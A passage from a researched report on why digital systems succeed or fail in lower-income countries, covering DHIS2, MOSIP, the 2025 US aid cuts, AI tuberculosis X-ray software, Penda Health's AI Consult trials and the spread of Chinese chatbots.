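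Richard Heeks attributed these failures to the design-reality gap, the difference between the conditions a system is designed for and those its users actually work in. One of his examples was a scientific information system for a fisheries ministry in East Africa. Its designers assumed that officials weighed formal evidence when making decisions, but the officials relied on informal information, gut feeling and politics, so they ignored the system's reports.

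Heeks rates the gap as low, medium or high on each of seven dimensions. One Laptop per Child, an American charity's plan to give every pupil in poor countries a cheap laptop, is a useful example because researchers studied it closely in Peru, an upper-middle-income country. The ratings in the table are illustrative and not Heeks's own. They draw on an Inter-American Development Bank evaluation described by OLPC News and on published accounts of the software.

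| Dimension | What the designers assumed | What rural Peruvian schools had | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Children would learn from the books and programs on the laptop | Little of the software followed the school curriculum | Medium |
| Technology | A sturdy laptop would need little upkeep | 10.5% of teachers received technical support | Medium |
| Processes | Children would explore by themselves, at school and at home | 43% of pupils did not take the laptop home | High |
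| Objectives and values | The laptop would belong to the child | Parents and teachers feared they would have to answer for any damage | High |
| Staffing and skills | Teachers could work out how to use it in lessons | 7% of teachers received help with teaching | High |
| Management systems and structures | Schools could release teachers for training | Teachers in one-room schools often had nobody to replace them | High |
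| Other resources | Teachers would find the time | Teachers would not travel to unpaid training in their holidays | Medium |

Most of the high ratings concern people and how schools work. A better laptop would have done little about them.

The founder of the charity One Laptop Per Child forecast shipments of up to 150 million laptops a year by the end of 2007. Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma (2009), in *One Laptop Per Child*, reported that only a few hundred thousand had reached anyone by June 2009. Over 40 countries eventually took part, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child*. A randomised trial in Peru found no effect on pupils' achievement or enrolment after 15 months.

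A later trial followed 531 rural Peruvian primary schools for ten years. Santiago Cueto and colleagues report in *Laptops in the Long Run* that schools given laptops did no better academically, with some evidence that their pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. These pupils were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to go to university. They became better at using computers, but their teachers made little use of the laptops in class. Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that the programme failed to improve schooling. The trial can't show which of the gaps was to blame, because every school with laptops got much the same package.

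One weakness of Heeks's framework is that anyone who knows a project failed can find gaps to explain it. Lessa, Negash and Belachew tried to avoid this in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success* by scoring the gaps in an Ethiopian city's land-records system while officials were still introducing it. The system already made records quicker to find, but public servants sometimes bypassed it for personal gain. The largest gaps were in management, staffing and what the people involved wanted, with smaller ones in parts of the technology. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero looked at cases where a system seems to fit its users but still disappoints the people who matter most to it, and argued that researchers must ask where the gaps come from.

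Heeks also pointed out that a system with no gap between its design and the way an office already works would change nothing, so projects that try to improve more run a greater risk of failure. In an old survey of World Bank projects that he cites, the ambitious and complex ones were the most likely to fail.

### How DHIS2 became routine

DHIS2, the health data system that most lower-income countries now use, grew out of work in South Africa. A study by Jørn Braa and Calle Hedberg, which Heeks cites, found that expensive computer systems in the country's public health service had widely failed and that staff made little use of the data. The two helped to start the Health Information Systems Programme (HISP) in Cape Town in the 1990s. Apartheid had left separate health departments that collected different figures on different forms. HISP worked with nurses and managers in a few districts to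 agree on a short list of figures that every clinic would report, and let each district or province add its own. It wrote a free program to handle them, which South Africa adopted nationwide. The University of Oslo then led the work on DHIS2, a web-based version, and Kenya made it the national system in 2011.

A clinic that uses DHIS2 typically counts the month's malaria cases, births and vaccinations and enters the totals online. If it has no internet connection, it sends a paper form to the district office, where a clerk types in the numbers. The software adds them up for each district and the country, and draws charts and maps. It can also hold records for individual patients, but many countries don't use it that way. Reporting totals takes far less equipment and training than keeping patient records, so what the system requires is fairly close to what an ordinary clinic has.

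*Now is the time to invest in locally-owned health data systems* (2025), by the DHIS2 team in Oslo, reports that ministries in more than 90 countries use the software, 75 of them at national scale. The team estimates that the health programmes reach 3.2 billion people, far more than have a record in the system.

Ministry staff can add a disease, a form or a new administrative district to DHIS2 without writing code. When they need help, they mostly turn to one of 23 local HISP groups in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 59 countries used DHIS2 for tasks such as tracking cases or issuing vaccination certificates, and many adapted their existing systems within weeks. Uganda used it during Ebola outbreaks, and Nigeria has used it to combine vaccination figures with stock levels.

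Ministries pay no licence fee for DHIS2, and most of the money for its programmers in Oslo has come from global health institutions and development agencies. A health official in Sri Lanka says her bureau's DHIS2 systems run entirely on government money, but other countries have relied on foreign grants for some or all of their technical staff. The Oslo team now wants countries to contribute from their own budgets, partly so that finance ministries see the cost.

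Researchers, including some in the HISP network, have questioned how much DHIS2 data is used. A 2022 review by Elaine Byrne and Johan Ivar Sæbø found few detailed accounts of health workers using it to make decisions. The Oslo team cites studies that link the system to better planning and fewer vaccine shortages, but most of them describe one country before and after the system was introduced, or compare clinics that may differ in other ways. Clinics can keep filling in forms for years because the ministry and its donors require them, so DHIS2 could be embedded even if its reports were as little use to district managers as the fisheries system was to its officials.

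Free software also leaves a ministry dependent on others to maintain it. If donors stopped paying the team in Oslo, countries could legally keep using and changing the code, but few have enough programmers to fix security flaws in a system that large.

### MOSIP and the price of leaving a supplier

National identity systems are even harder to replace. They hold the fingerprints, face images or iris scans of millions of people. If one company supplies the scanners, database and matching software and keeps its formats secret, a government that wants to replace the company may have to register everyone again.

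MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform, is an attempt to avoid lock-in, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026). An institute in Bangalore, India, developed the core software, which handles registration and checks identities. Governments can use it freely and buy the other parts from competing companies. These parts connect through published standards, so a government should be able to replace its scanners without replacing the database. The Gates Foundation, the Tata Trusts, the Omidyar Network and Norad, Norway's aid agency, fund the project, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP (Modular Open-Source Identification Platform)*. Norad has also long funded DHIS2.

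MOSIP spread quickly. *MOSIP Lessons Learned* (2024), from DIAL, a non-profit that promotes shared digital systems, reports that over 100 million identities were issued with it in about five years. The Philippines, Ethiopia and Morocco were introducing it nationally, while Sierra Leone, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Madagascar and Niger were running pilots. By February 2026, 29 countries had signed agreements, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP Connect 2026 targets sustainability, practical use cases for digital ID* (2026). Signing an agreement commits a government to very little, though, and some of the pilots may end as the Ugandan ones did.

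It is too early to know how well MOSIP prevents lock-in. Most of the first countries to use it were giving people a digital identity for the first time, and more countries have only recently begun to discuss moving from an older system, according to Biometric Update's *Brownfield implementations represent MOSIP's next wave of national digital IDs* (2026). A government also needs several firms that can install and support the software, or it will depend on the first one it hired. There are few such firms, according to Biometric Update's *Open source software for DPI market still largely underdeveloped, research finds*. MOSIP's managers name poor fit with local conditions and technological dependence as two main obstacles, and teams from Ethiopia and Cambodia now help write new tools, according to Biometric Update's *Co-creation gives MOSIP development a lift on path to sustainability*.

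### The American cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid, and then cancelled most of the programmes of its aid agency, USAID. The Devex opinion piece *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* puts the share at 83%. The cuts tested whether digital systems could run without their donor.

Three surveys tried to measure the damage within about ten weeks. The World Health Organization published its results in *The impact of suspensions and reductions in health official development assistance* (2025), and the Oslo team describes the other two.

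| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Health Data Collaborative, February | 79 respondents in 37 countries, 90% of them outside government | 33% of the systems they reported on were fully operational |
| WHO, March to early April | 65 WHO country offices | 45% saw disruption to routine health information systems |
| HISP network, by early April | Local groups that support DHIS2 | All national DHIS2 systems were online, some with disruptions |

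The surveys asked different people about different things. Charities that ran American projects lost the most and dominated the first survey. The HISP groups were judging systems they help to run. WHO's figures are more neutral, but only 65 of the 108 offices that took part in its exercise answered this question. If the other 43 saw no disruption, the share of all offices reporting it would be about 27%.

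Even within Kenya, accounts differed on where health data was held and whether the government could reach it. *Duale wants health data moved to local servers* (Muchangi, 2025) reports that health officials said in March that they had lost access to the underlying data in their systems. A ministry report that month listed seven platforms in difficulty, including KenyaEMR, which holds the records of HIV patients, and systems for vaccine stocks and blood donations. On 4 April the ministry told the public that HIV data was safe on its own servers. But Muchangi reports that most health platforms ran on servers operated by USAID-funded organisations, and TechCabal's *Kenya plans to relocate health data from the US* places them in the United States. In May the health minister said that Kenya needed health data systems under local management.

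Kenya's national DHIS2 was also on the ministry's list, and UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025) mentions media reports that people could not access its data. These reports qualify the HISP network's claim that every national system stayed online, since a server can be running while officials cannot use it. *A Year After USAID* (Powell and Badiee, 2026) reported that the loss of access was temporary in Kenya and Zambia.

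DATIM, a global database owned by the American HIV programme PEPFAR, went offline almost overnight, while most national systems built on the same open-source software, DHIS2, kept working. The software therefore can't explain the difference. PEPFAR paid for DATIM to meet its own reporting needs, whereas ministries owned the national systems and had staff who could run them. Kenya's medical records system, KenyaEMR, also uses open-source code, but that didn't help officials who could not reach the server.

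Ministries rarely replaced the American money with their own. In WHO's survey, 43% of the offices that answered said countries had strengthened partnerships with other donors to protect health data, 17% reported more government funding, and 12% reported that the country had taken over a system that donors used to support. Uganda's health ministry did take over 16 national systems in March 2026, which Makerere University and PEPFAR had built over 15 years (Atwiine, 2026, *Uganda Replaces Paper Records with Digital Health Systems*), and it now has to pay for them.

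### Did donors choose these systems?

Donors chose or at least shaped most of the systems that failed. According to Heeks, aid agencies, consultants, technology vendors and Western-educated civil servants carried foreign designs into African governments. Because of such civil servants, a ministry can pick an unsuitable system without any pressure from a donor. Peru's own government ran the laptop programme, and South Africa's government put touch-screen kiosks in remote communities, then removed them within a year because their content was neither local nor up to date.

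Ministries had more say over DHIS2, but nurses and clerks did not choose it, apart from those who worked with HISP in its first South African districts. Unlike mobile money users, health workers can't easily stop using a system their employer requires. They influence it through how carefully they enter numbers.

Of the four factors, local adaptation best explains which systems lasted. DHIS2 required little work from clinics, and ministries could change it themselves with help from people in their region. But HISP also had about three decades of support, while a typical pilot had a few years. A pilot supported for as long might have adapted too, so the evidence isn't enough to fully separate the effect of good adaptation from that of long funding.

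Cost mattered mostly after the grant ended. Free licences made DHIS2 and MOSIP easy to start, and a system survived if someone kept paying for staff and hosting. The same will apply to the AI tools that donors now fund in clinics, some of which also carry a fee for each question.

Evidence of safety or benefit had little influence on which systems governments chose. Peru ordered laptops before it had any trial results, and DHIS2 spread from ministry to ministry because neighbours used it and donors supported it. Uganda's halt was the main government attempt to require a check before new projects began, and that check focused more on coordination than on evidence.

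People rarely seem to have objected to the software's country of origin, perhaps because Norway and India had few disputes with the buyers. But the funder's home country mattered a great deal. The United States paid for the people and servers behind Kenya's health records, so American officials did not need to read the data or plant anything in the software to disrupt the records. Some governments have since made local control a goal, though they often pursue it with another foreign partner. Senegal's new digital strategy calls for keeping sensitive public data at home, and Powell and Badiee report that the Japanese aid agency is helping to build part of it.

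## Does proof of safety lead to adoption?

Evidence of safety made little difference to people choosing mobile money, phone networks or clinic software in lower-income countries, partly because most of them could judge the technology by using it. People have more reason to want outside evidence about AI, because a nurse who cannot read an X-ray, for example, cannot tell whether software has read it correctly.

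Evidence of safety has three main sources. Researchers can run trials that compare people who use a tool with people who don't. A trusted body, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) or a medical regulator, can check a product against a fixed standard and certify it. AI companies also test their own models and publish the scores. Few of the people who choose AI systems read this evidence, so its effect on adoption depends largely on whether someone turns it into a rule about what to buy.

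### Software that reads chest X-rays

Almost 2.5 million people a year fall ill with tuberculosis (TB) and never get a diagnosis, according to *A New Front Line* (Sands, 2026). Peter Sands heads the Global Fund, which pays for TB programmes in poorer countries. A chest X-ray can reveal the disease before a person starts to cough, but someone has to read it. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*.

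Software can read the X-rays instead, giving each digital image a score for how abnormal the lungs look. The TB programme chooses a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gets a laboratory test. Sensitivity is the share of people with TB whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without TB whom it clears. A lower threshold catches more cases but also sends more people without TB for tests.

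WHO's experts accepted only evaluations that used X-rays the developers had never seen, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. They had three such evaluations of three products, CAD4TB from the Netherlands, Lunit Insight CXR from South Korea and qXR from India, and did not know which product was which. They compared how many healthy people each product and human readers cleared when the product's threshold was low enough to catch 90% of confirmed cases. Results for both software and people varied so much from place to place that the two ranges largely overlapped. The experts also thought the human readers in these studies were probably better than the general doctors who read X-rays in many clinics, so the comparison may have been unfair to the software.

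All of this evidence was about accuracy and did not show whether patients lived longer. In March 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation, which WHO (2025) has kept in its guidelines, is conditional, so countries should weigh it against their own circumstances. The World Bank also cites a trial in Malawi in which computer-aided screening helped patients start treatment.

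### From a recommendation to a purchase

The Stop TB Partnership runs the Global Drug Facility, a UN-hosted service that buys TB medicines and equipment for public programmes. The facility began offering TB software in August 2021, five months after WHO's recommendation (Stop TB Partnership, 2021). CAD4TB cost $16,700, and InferRead DR Chest, from the Chinese company Infervision, cost $5,000. Both prices covered a permanent licence for unlimited readings, the necessary hardware, installation, training and a year of support.

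The partnership compared these prices with a fee of $0.70 per X-ray. A site that takes 100 X-rays a day would pay $70 a day in fees, which would add up to the price of InferRead after 72 working days and that of CAD4TB after 239. The portable X-ray machines cost far more, at $49,000 or $66,750, so software made up between 7% and 25% of the combined price of machine and software.

The facility buys only products that meet its quality rules. According to *Promoting Access to TB Products* (Babaley, 2024), medical software can qualify through a recommendation from WHO's TB programme, approval by a recognised regulator, review by a WHO expert panel, or WHO prequalification, which checks individual products. InferRead was not one of the three products that WHO had reviewed, so it presumably qualified by another route. A health ministry official does not need to read any of the studies, only to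 know that a product is in the catalogue.

Donor money followed, with the Global Fund spending over $193 million on AI-supported TB screening in more than 20 countries between 2021 and 2025 (Sands, 2025, *How AI Is Accelerating the Fight Against an Ancient Killer*). That averages under $10 million per country over five years, and if those prices are typical, most of it probably went to X-ray equipment. By March 2026, the Global Fund was paying for some screening of this kind in over 22 countries, but that count is weak evidence of how many clinics use the software routinely.

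WHO's recommendation was one of several causes of this growth. Lighter X-ray machines had recently come onto the market, and countries were trying to find the patients they had missed during the Covid-19 pandemic. Sands points out that programmes found 8.2 million people with TB in 2023, up from 7.5 million in 2022, and calls the Global Fund's work a proof of concept. But the number had been recovering from a low of 5.8 million in 2020 and would probably have risen without AI.

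Certification has also changed how the makers behave. By 2024 they had released new versions of the three products that WHO had reviewed, and many new brands were on sale. WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a Geneva non-profit, tested it on an independent platform. Six products met the standard, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a European patient group's copy of WHO's announcement. WHO can remove a prequalified product from its list if the maker stops complying with the technical requirements, according to WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software*.

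In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility invited software suppliers to apply for preselection by the end of the year, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). It will invite those that pass to bid for later contracts. For makers that want to sell to public TB programmes, a test is part of the cost of entering the market.

### Setting the threshold

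A clinic with a certified tool still has to choose a threshold for flagging possible TB. WHO's experts distinguished triage, which sorts people who come to a clinic with symptoms, from screening, which looks for TB among people who have not sought help. Typically, 10% to 20% of people in triage have TB, compared with less than 5% in screening. The table shows what this difference means for 1,000 people, using invented accuracy figures of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for the low threshold, and 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity for the high one.

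| Setting | Threshold | People with TB | Cases found | Laboratory tests | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Low | 150 | 135 | 390 | 2.9 |
| Triage | High | 150 | 120 | 205 | 1.7 |
| Screening | Low | 10 | 9 | 306 | 34 |
| Screening | High | 10 | 8 | 107 | 13 |

Raising the threshold saves nearly 200 tests in both settings, but it misses 15 more people with TB in triage and one more in screening. A programme short of test cartridges might sensibly use the high threshold for a village screening day and the low one in a clinic.

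The accuracy of TB-detection software depends on who comes for an X-ray, so a programme can't look it up in advance. People whose TB is found through screening tend to be at an earlier stage, which is harder to see. Scars from an old infection can look like a new one, so a threshold that works in one district may raise too many false alarms in another where more people have had TB. To calibrate the software, a programme can X-ray a sample of local people, give all of them the laboratory test, and work out how many cases each threshold would have caught. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review of the research, lists the conditions for success as accuracy, calibration, a good fit with clinic routines and enough capacity for confirmatory tests.

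The World Bank compares two cost studies that reached opposite conclusions. A government assessment in the Indian state of Maharashtra found that qXR was cheaper and more accurate than the radiologists who read X-rays at clinics. At lung health camps in Nigeria that used portable X-ray machines, screening people with the software as well as a symptom check found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably. The Indian clinics were already taking X-rays, while the Nigerian camps had to pay for the machines.

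Certification made the software eligible for donor funding, but cost and the number of cases found still affect how much of it donors will pay for. The Global Fund (2026) suggests using X-rays read by software to save test cartridges, but puts mass chest X-ray camps for the general population among its lower priorities. WHO (2025) named the lack of cheap, accurate tools as the main obstacle to wider TB screening.

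### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health, a social enterprise that has run clinics in Nairobi since 2012, adopted an AI tool without waiting for outside approval. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see patients without a doctor present. Penda first built decision trees into its medical records software. These gave reminders about some common conditions but could not handle the variety of patients. It then added a language model that commented on a case when a clinician asked.

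*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that Penda's staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases from that version and saw some improvements in care, which gave them the confidence to develop the tool further. An audit of that size is a weak test of safety, because if the tool caused harm in one case in 100, a random sample of 100 would contain no such case 37% of the time.

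The later version, AI Consult, runs automatically as the clinician types. It sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows a red alert if the model finds a possible serious error. Michigan Public (2026) reported on an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. Njeri, the clinical officer, said she would have sent the child home on any other day. She credited the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

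OpenAI and Penda worked together on the first large study of AI Consult. A second team then ran a randomised trial, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Most of this team came from a Kenyan research programme and British universities, but three members worked for Penda.

| | First study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
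| Size | 39,849 visits in 15 clinics | 9,691 patients in 16 clinics |
| Efforts to get clinicians to use it | Coaching by colleagues, feedback and recognition | No extra incentives or enforcement |
| Main measure | Errors that doctors found in the visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without |

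The first result may partly reflect better notes, because the doctors judged each visit from its record. A clinician who wrote down more could look more competent without treating patients any better. The trial found better notes too, but its reviewers also rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed slightly more often in the group with AI Consult, but this raw comparison can mislead because the researchers randomised 103 clinicians, who were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. About 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure, so five fewer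 would be a worthwhile gain, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. The researchers think any benefit is probably modest.

The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but they warn that the trial could not detect rare harms. They estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so the software may have had less to correct than it would in an ordinary public clinic.

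Good advice did not always change what clinicians did. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. Penda's coaching in the first study may therefore have mattered as much as the quality of the model.

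The model cost $0.04 per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, though these figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the software. The trial's results came out on 26 June 2026 (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026), and Penda was still using AI Consult months before then. A small internal audit was enough for Penda to start using the tool, and the trial came afterwards.

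### How little evidence there is

Buyers who want to see a trial before adopting an AI tool will rarely find one. For a World Bank background paper reviewing research on AI for frontline health workers, Anja Sautmann and Jonas Weinert used OpenAI's GPT-5 to help screen more than 280,000 papers in March 2026 and found 9,762 studies of health tools that use AI. Only 57 of these had tested a tool for frontline staff with real patients in a low-resource setting, and 17 of the 57 measured the tool's effect on patients' health, the quality of care or efficiency.

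The World Bank summarises this too broadly when it says that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure such effects. The figure comes from 17 of 9,762 articles, but Sautmann and Weinert excluded hospital tools and studies in well-resourced settings before they looked at what the rest measured. A rigorous trial in a German hospital would not be among the 17. The 0.2% is the share of studies that can directly help a poorer country decide what to give its frontline staff.

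TB software is much easier to test than a clinical chatbot. It answers one question about one image, and a laboratory can check the answer. A chatbot must handle any complaint a patient brings, and users may be poor judges of its advice. In a Nigerian study cited by the World Bank, health workers found a language model's feedback helpful but struggled to tell good advice from bad. The model also did not reliably identify missed diagnoses.

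The World Bank calls language models in frontline care "not yet a priority", but reports that philanthropists and technology companies are putting large sums into them. These funders are not waiting for proof that patients benefit. They may be right to pay for trials at this stage, but a ministry that accepts a free pilot could easily mistake a donor's interest for evidence of that benefit.

### Do buyers respond to visible quality?

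A study of Nigerian firms provides a cleaner test, though it concerns accountants and marketing firms rather than AI. According to Anderson and McKenzie's *What Prevents More Small Firms from Using Professional Business Services?*, small firms often don't know which providers exist or which are good. When Anderson and McKenzie gave some firms information about providers, including quality ratings, the average rating of the firms' preferred providers rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of five. The World Bank cites this result as evidence that buyers shift towards providers with better ratings.

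Ratings changed which provider the firms wanted, but according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the firms were no more likely to hire anyone over the next six months. This can't be because the services were useless. Anderson and McKenzie had already found that subsidising firms to use such services did more good than training the owners, as the World Bank's *What prevents more small firms from purchasing professional business services?* explains.

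Proof of safety may do little to get firms to start using AI. In a World Bank survey of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, those not using AI mostly gave lack of knowledge or high cost as the reason. Better safety evidence would not make AI cheaper, but it could affect which product a firm picks once it has decided to buy.

Publicity can also improve products without changing which ones people choose. The World Bank cites audits that publicly named companies whose face-recognition software made more mistakes with some groups than others. The named companies cut their errors substantially within months, while untested competitors did not. Customers in lower-income countries may benefit from such improvements even if they have never heard of the audits.

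### DeepSeek's spread

Developers can download models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without asking a ministry or a donor. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three of these models. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

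The downloads are weaker evidence against the value of safety than they look. They came before the evaluation, so they can't show how developers responded to it. The figures are also worldwide, and a developer may download a model only to try it. Developers had reason to be wary of the evaluator, since the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Some developers run the models on their own machines and add their own safeguards, which an evaluation of the model alone does not cover.

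Price may have mattered more to them. In the 2025 evaluation, a comparable American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best. But by spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

That evaluation also shows why a company's own tests are poor evidence. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while the government's tests, some of which used non-public questions, put it level with one about eight months old. Both sets of tests measured capability, not safety, but a developer who relies on a company's safety scores has the same problem. Good scores don't guarantee adoption either. OpenAI reported that its models' scores on HealthBench, its own test of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3, yet it described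 adoption in health care as slow.

### Does safety win markets?

Lutnick thinks proof of safety leads to adoption. He said that setting standards, along with innovation and security, would keep the United States in the lead. If buyers prefer safe products, companies that invest in safety will gain customers, and publishing test results will speed this up. The Nigerian firms' preferences and the face-recognition audits give this view some support.

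The opposing view is that proof of safety matters only where a gatekeeper demands it. The adoption of TB software supports this view. Public programmes bought the software through an agency that sold only approved products, so makers submitted to testing to get onto its list. By contrast, developers could use DeepSeek's models without any gatekeeper's approval, and the models spread despite their weaknesses.

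Differences in stakes explain some of the disagreement. In the earlier example, the student needed to be at least 33% confident in a free chatbot before using it, and the farmer at least 67%. Suppose both think it is right 80% of the time, and a critical evaluation persuades them that it is right only 60% of the time. The student will keep using it, but the farmer should stop. Evidence can therefore change individual choices without a gatekeeper if the stakes are high and the person sees and believes the evidence, though few farmers will ever see an evaluation of a chatbot.

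The gatekeeper view fits the evidence better, at least for lower-income countries. Penda is an exception because it had the staff and records to check a tool for itself. Gatekeeping is also hard to extend to chatbots. WHO took about five years to go from reviewing three TB products in 2020 to approving six in 2025, but AI companies replace their models several times a year, so a chatbot's certificate could be out of date before a ministry signs the contract.

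A gatekeeper's influence also depends on its budget. In December 2024, a month before the American aid freeze, Babaley described the Global Drug Facility as largely funded by USAID. A ministry that buys with its own money doesn't have to use the facility's catalogue, and unless its own regulator requires a certificate, it can choose the cheapest product.

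## Does the vendor's home country matter?

When the US government published its tests of DeepSeek, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. Almost every lower-income country relies on foreign AI, so people there can only choose which country's AI to use. They may like or distrust the country a system comes from, or worry that its government will cut them off. But many people use a particular chatbot because it is the one they can get, so usage figures don't show whether they prefer it.

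### How far Chinese chatbots spread

In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, compared visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services. Their figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic from a sample of devices.

Total visits rose from 2.4 billion in April 2024 to nearly 8.2 billion in August 2025. Chinese services received about 3% of visits at the end of 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Visits to Chinese services rose from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, and their share reached 13%. By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6%, and the American share was about 93%, because visits to Chinese services declined while visits to American ones kept growing.

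Before R1, hardly anyone outside mainland China and Hong Kong used Chinese services. Between January and August 2025, these services received more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11. Their share rose in all 135 countries, from 5.1% to 35.3% in Yemen but only from 0.4% to 4.4% in the United States. The largest gains were in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America, while gains were small in most countries in Europe, East Asia and South Asia.

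Poorer countries turned to Chinese services more than rich ones did after DeepSeek released R1. In 2024, a country's income per person had no relationship with the Chinese share of its visits. After R1 the correlation was −0.25, and it remained significant when Wang and Siler-Evans controlled for the previous year's share and for political freedom. That correlation explains only about 6% of the variation between countries. Yemen also counts as much as India in it, though India has more than thirty times as many people. Across lower-middle-income countries combined, ChatGPT was still far ahead of DeepSeek in April 2025, so most chatbot users there were using American AI.

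### Price, languages and diplomacy

Wang and Siler-Evans considered three possible reasons people choose Chinese or American AI services over the other country's, and concluded that none explained much. Developers paid between a sixth and a quarter as much for Chinese models as for American ones, but all the main services had a free version, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. DeepSeek claimed to support 102 languages in July 2025 and ChatGPT between 50 and 75, so American services no longer had a clear lead in language support. Chinese embassies had announced more AI cooperation than American ones, but events such as embassy workshops are unlikely to influence ordinary users, such as students who want help with an essay.

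These arguments are largely untested. The researchers did not check whether countries with more Chinese announcements used more Chinese AI, although they had figures for both. They counted the languages that companies claim to support, which is weak evidence of how well a model writes in any of them. Price may have mattered even to people who paid nothing, because free versions differ in how much they let heavy users do without a subscription. In July 2025, ChatGPT allowed 25 free messages an hour and Claude ten every five hours, while the researchers listed no such limits for the Chinese services.

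Wang and Siler-Evans rule out other explanations and suggest that quality had held Chinese services back. Chinese chatbots were already cheap before R1, but few foreigners used them until one was good enough, and then use jumped in every country. This is a persuasive explanation of the jump's timing. But R1 was also front-page news around the world for weeks, and the Chinese share later fell, as one would expect if many people had tried DeepSeek out of curiosity and gone back to ChatGPT.

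The speed of the change suggests that people were not very loyal to American services. Switching chatbots takes a minute and requires no retraining or file conversion. Wang and Siler-Evans therefore describe the American lead as fragile, though they say it is still unclear what decides between two good services. They think political alignment may be the next most important factor after quality, since Chinese services gained most in countries close to China and least among American allies.

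### What web traffic leaves out

Like other web-traffic data, the RAND figures omit phone apps, downloaded models and developers' direct requests to models. Leaving out downloaded models probably understates Chinese use, because many Chinese models can be downloaded and most leading American ones cannot. Leaving out apps affects the comparison less, because by June 2025 people had installed DeepSeek's app about a tenth as often as the ChatGPT and Google Gemini apps combined, roughly in line with the web figures. Web data also understate American use because they omit Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

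Developers have moved towards Chinese models much faster than the public has. Wang and Siler-Evans cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, showing that Chinese models handled about 16% of its text in August 2025, measured in tokens (short pieces of words). *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, reports that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens there in the week of 5 to 11 October 2026 and American models 18.97 trillion, the 24th week in a row that Chinese models had led.

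Those two figures make up 50% and 11% of the week's total of 172 trillion tokens, and the article does not explain who processed the rest. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and so don't appear in its rankings. The figures are global, so they cannot show what programmers in Lagos or Dhaka use. Still, a Chinese label is clearly no great deterrent to people who build software. Model downloads have shifted in the same direction. The American share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, fell from 60% four years ago to 16% by November 2025, according to The Wire China, a news magazine.

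### DeepSeek's share in African countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's share of AI use by country. It gives exact figures for China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%) and Russia (43%), none of which is a lower-income country. It shows African countries only as shaded bands on a map, and reports that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions.

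Journalists nevertheless published exact figures for African countries, and the figures conflict. *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026), in the *Financial Times*, gave 18% for Ethiopia and 17% for Zimbabwe, and heise online's *Microsoft warns of China's dominance in emerging markets* repeated those figures. An Associated Press story, published by ClickOrlando as *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, put both countries between 11% and 14%, along with Uganda and Niger. The *Financial Times* and the Associated Press both attributed their figures to Microsoft, but the two sets fall in different bands of Microsoft's map, so at least one must be wrong or refer to something else.

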